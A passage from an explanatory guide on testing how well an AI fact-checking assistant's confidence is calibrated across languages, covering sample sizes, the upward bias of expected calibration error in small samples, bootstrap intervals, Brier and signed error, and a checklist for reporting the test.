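Testing calibration takes more claims, because the newsroom needs enough wrong verdicts as well as right ones. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test models that predict patients' risks. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite rules of thumb of at least 100 cases with each outcome for basic measures and at least 200 for a calibration curve. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, the newsroom would need about 500 claims to get 100 wrong verdicts, or 1,000 to get 200.

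| Aim | Claims per language |
|---|---|
| Tell 80% accuracy from 70%, matched claims with $D = 0.20$ | 150 |
| Tell 80% accuracy from 70%, different claims | 290 |
| Tell 80% accuracy from 75%, different claims | 1,090 |
| Get 100 wrong verdicts at 80% accuracy | 500 |
| Get 200 wrong verdicts at 80% accuracy | 1,000 |

These rules are only a starting point. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 cases with each outcome can give imprecise estimates of calibration. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size for each model. For a model that predicts whether covid patients will get worse in hospital, they arrived at 949 patients. They also simulated tests of the same model with only 100 patients, assuming that it was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate ranged from about 60% to 100%.

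A newsroom that receives ten checkable claims a week would need 29 weeks to collect 290. The developer may update the assistant in that time, which is another reason to run both language versions on the same day. Several newsrooms could pool their claims.

### Why small samples exaggerate ECE

A small test will usually give even a perfectly calibrated assistant an expected calibration error (ECE) above zero. If such an assistant gives ten verdicts at 80% confidence, there is only a 30% chance that exactly eight will be right. Getting seven or nine right would produce an error of ten points, and because ECE uses absolute values, errors in opposite directions don't cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate is too high for this reason, and that the excess can differ between models.

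With $n$ verdicts divided equally into $B$ groups and accuracy near $a$ in all of them, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated assistant will average roughly:

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)\,B}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, this gives:

| Verdicts | ECE with 10 groups | ECE with 5 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 7% |
| 290 | 6% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 2% |

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 English claims and 100 Pashto claims, and sorts the results in each language into ten groups by confidence. Even if the assistant were perfectly calibrated in both languages, the developer could report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3% in English and 10% in Pashto, because smaller samples produce larger chance errors.

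The simplest precautions are to use the same number of claims in each language and to divide them by confidence into about five groups of equal size, though *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of groups depends on the sample size. Developers can also estimate the upward bias in the measured calibration error and subtract it, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proposes. This correction helps most when the sample is small or there are many groups.

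A bootstrap interval shows how much a result might vary with a different sample of claims. A program draws 290 claims at random from the 290 in the test, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result. It repeats this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw should keep a claim together with its English version and other messages about the same rumour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise draws whole questions with all their paraphrases, and cites research that found the error margins in typical evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does bootstrap and paired calculations.

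The bootstrap doesn't remove the excess in ECE. To see whether chance alone could produce an ECE of 6%, the newsroom can simulate an assistant whose stated confidences are all correct. Each simulated verdict is marked right or wrong at random, with the stated confidence as its probability of being right, and ECE is calculated over many such runs. If it often reaches 6%, the test hasn't shown that the assistant is badly calibrated. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead gives a formula for the confidence interval of a related measure that squares the errors.

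The Brier score and the signed error should be reported beside ECE. The Brier score doesn't sort claims into groups, so chance errors within groups don't inflate it as they do ECE, and it is easy to compare claim by claim between languages. The signed error is average confidence minus accuracy, and it shows whether the assistant is overconfident or underconfident overall. Chance errors in opposite directions cancel out in the signed error. At 80% accuracy, its margin of error is about 5 points either way with 290 claims and 2.5 points with 1,000. Real errors can cancel out too, so an assistant that is overconfident in its "false" verdicts and underconfident in its "true" ones could have a signed error of zero.

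### Estimating accuracy without marked answers

Many languages have no fact-checkers with time to judge hundreds of claims. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, tried to estimate a model's accuracy in a language without marked answers in that language. They tested 11 open models on exam questions in eight Turkic languages, four of them in two scripts, plus English and Russian.

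Their idea was that a model that knows a language will be about equally certain from one question to the next, while a model that doesn't will handle some questions confidently and struggle with others. Their estimate combines three numbers:

- how much the length of the pieces into which the model splits words varies, divided by the average number of pieces per word
- how much the model's uncertainty varies from question to question
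- the model's accuracy on English and Russian questions

When a model's accuracy in each language was predicted from the results in the others, the predictions were off by 7.7 points on average. Using the model's average accuracy in the other languages as the prediction gave an average error of 11.1 points. For pairs of languages, the first method correctly predicted which one a model was more accurate in 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

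The variation in uncertainty, which was the main idea, added little. The full estimate explained 75% of the differences in accuracy, and the other two numbers alone explained 73%. The estimate also worked less well for models it hadn't been fitted to, and it underestimated the strongest model's accuracy by almost ten points on average.

This method could help a developer decide which open models are worth testing in Pashto, but it can't replace the test. Its average error of 7.7 points is nearly as large as the gap the newsroom wants to detect. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which chat apps don't show, and Galyukshev and Alimova tried it only on multiple-choice questions. Because it predicts accuracy rather than calibration, a developer would have to subtract the predicted accuracy from the model's average confidence, and only a very large difference would be informative.

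They also found that the models were 7.6 points more accurate on Kazakh questions in Cyrillic than on the same questions in Latin letters. A test should therefore include claims in every script used to write the language, with separate results for each.

### What a report of the test should state

- The assistant's version and settings, whether it could search the web, and the dates of the test
- Where the claims came from, how the testers sampled them, and which topics, dialects and scripts they cover
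- How many claims were true, false, mixed or unsettled, and any weights applied to them
- Who translated the claims into English, and whether the assistant judged both versions on the same day
- The exact wording of the questions in the original language, and the form in which the assistant gave its confidence
- Who gave the reference verdicts, how often they agreed, and how the testers converted local ratings
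- How the scoring treated "not enough evidence" and unusable replies
- Whether an AI judge marked any answers, and how often it agreed with speakers of that language
- Accuracy, coverage, signed error, Brier score, AUROC and ECE in each language, with intervals and the number of groups used for ECE
- The same results separately for "true" and "false" verdicts
- The difference between the matched versions, with its interval
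- How often the assistant found an existing fact-check, and the results without those claims
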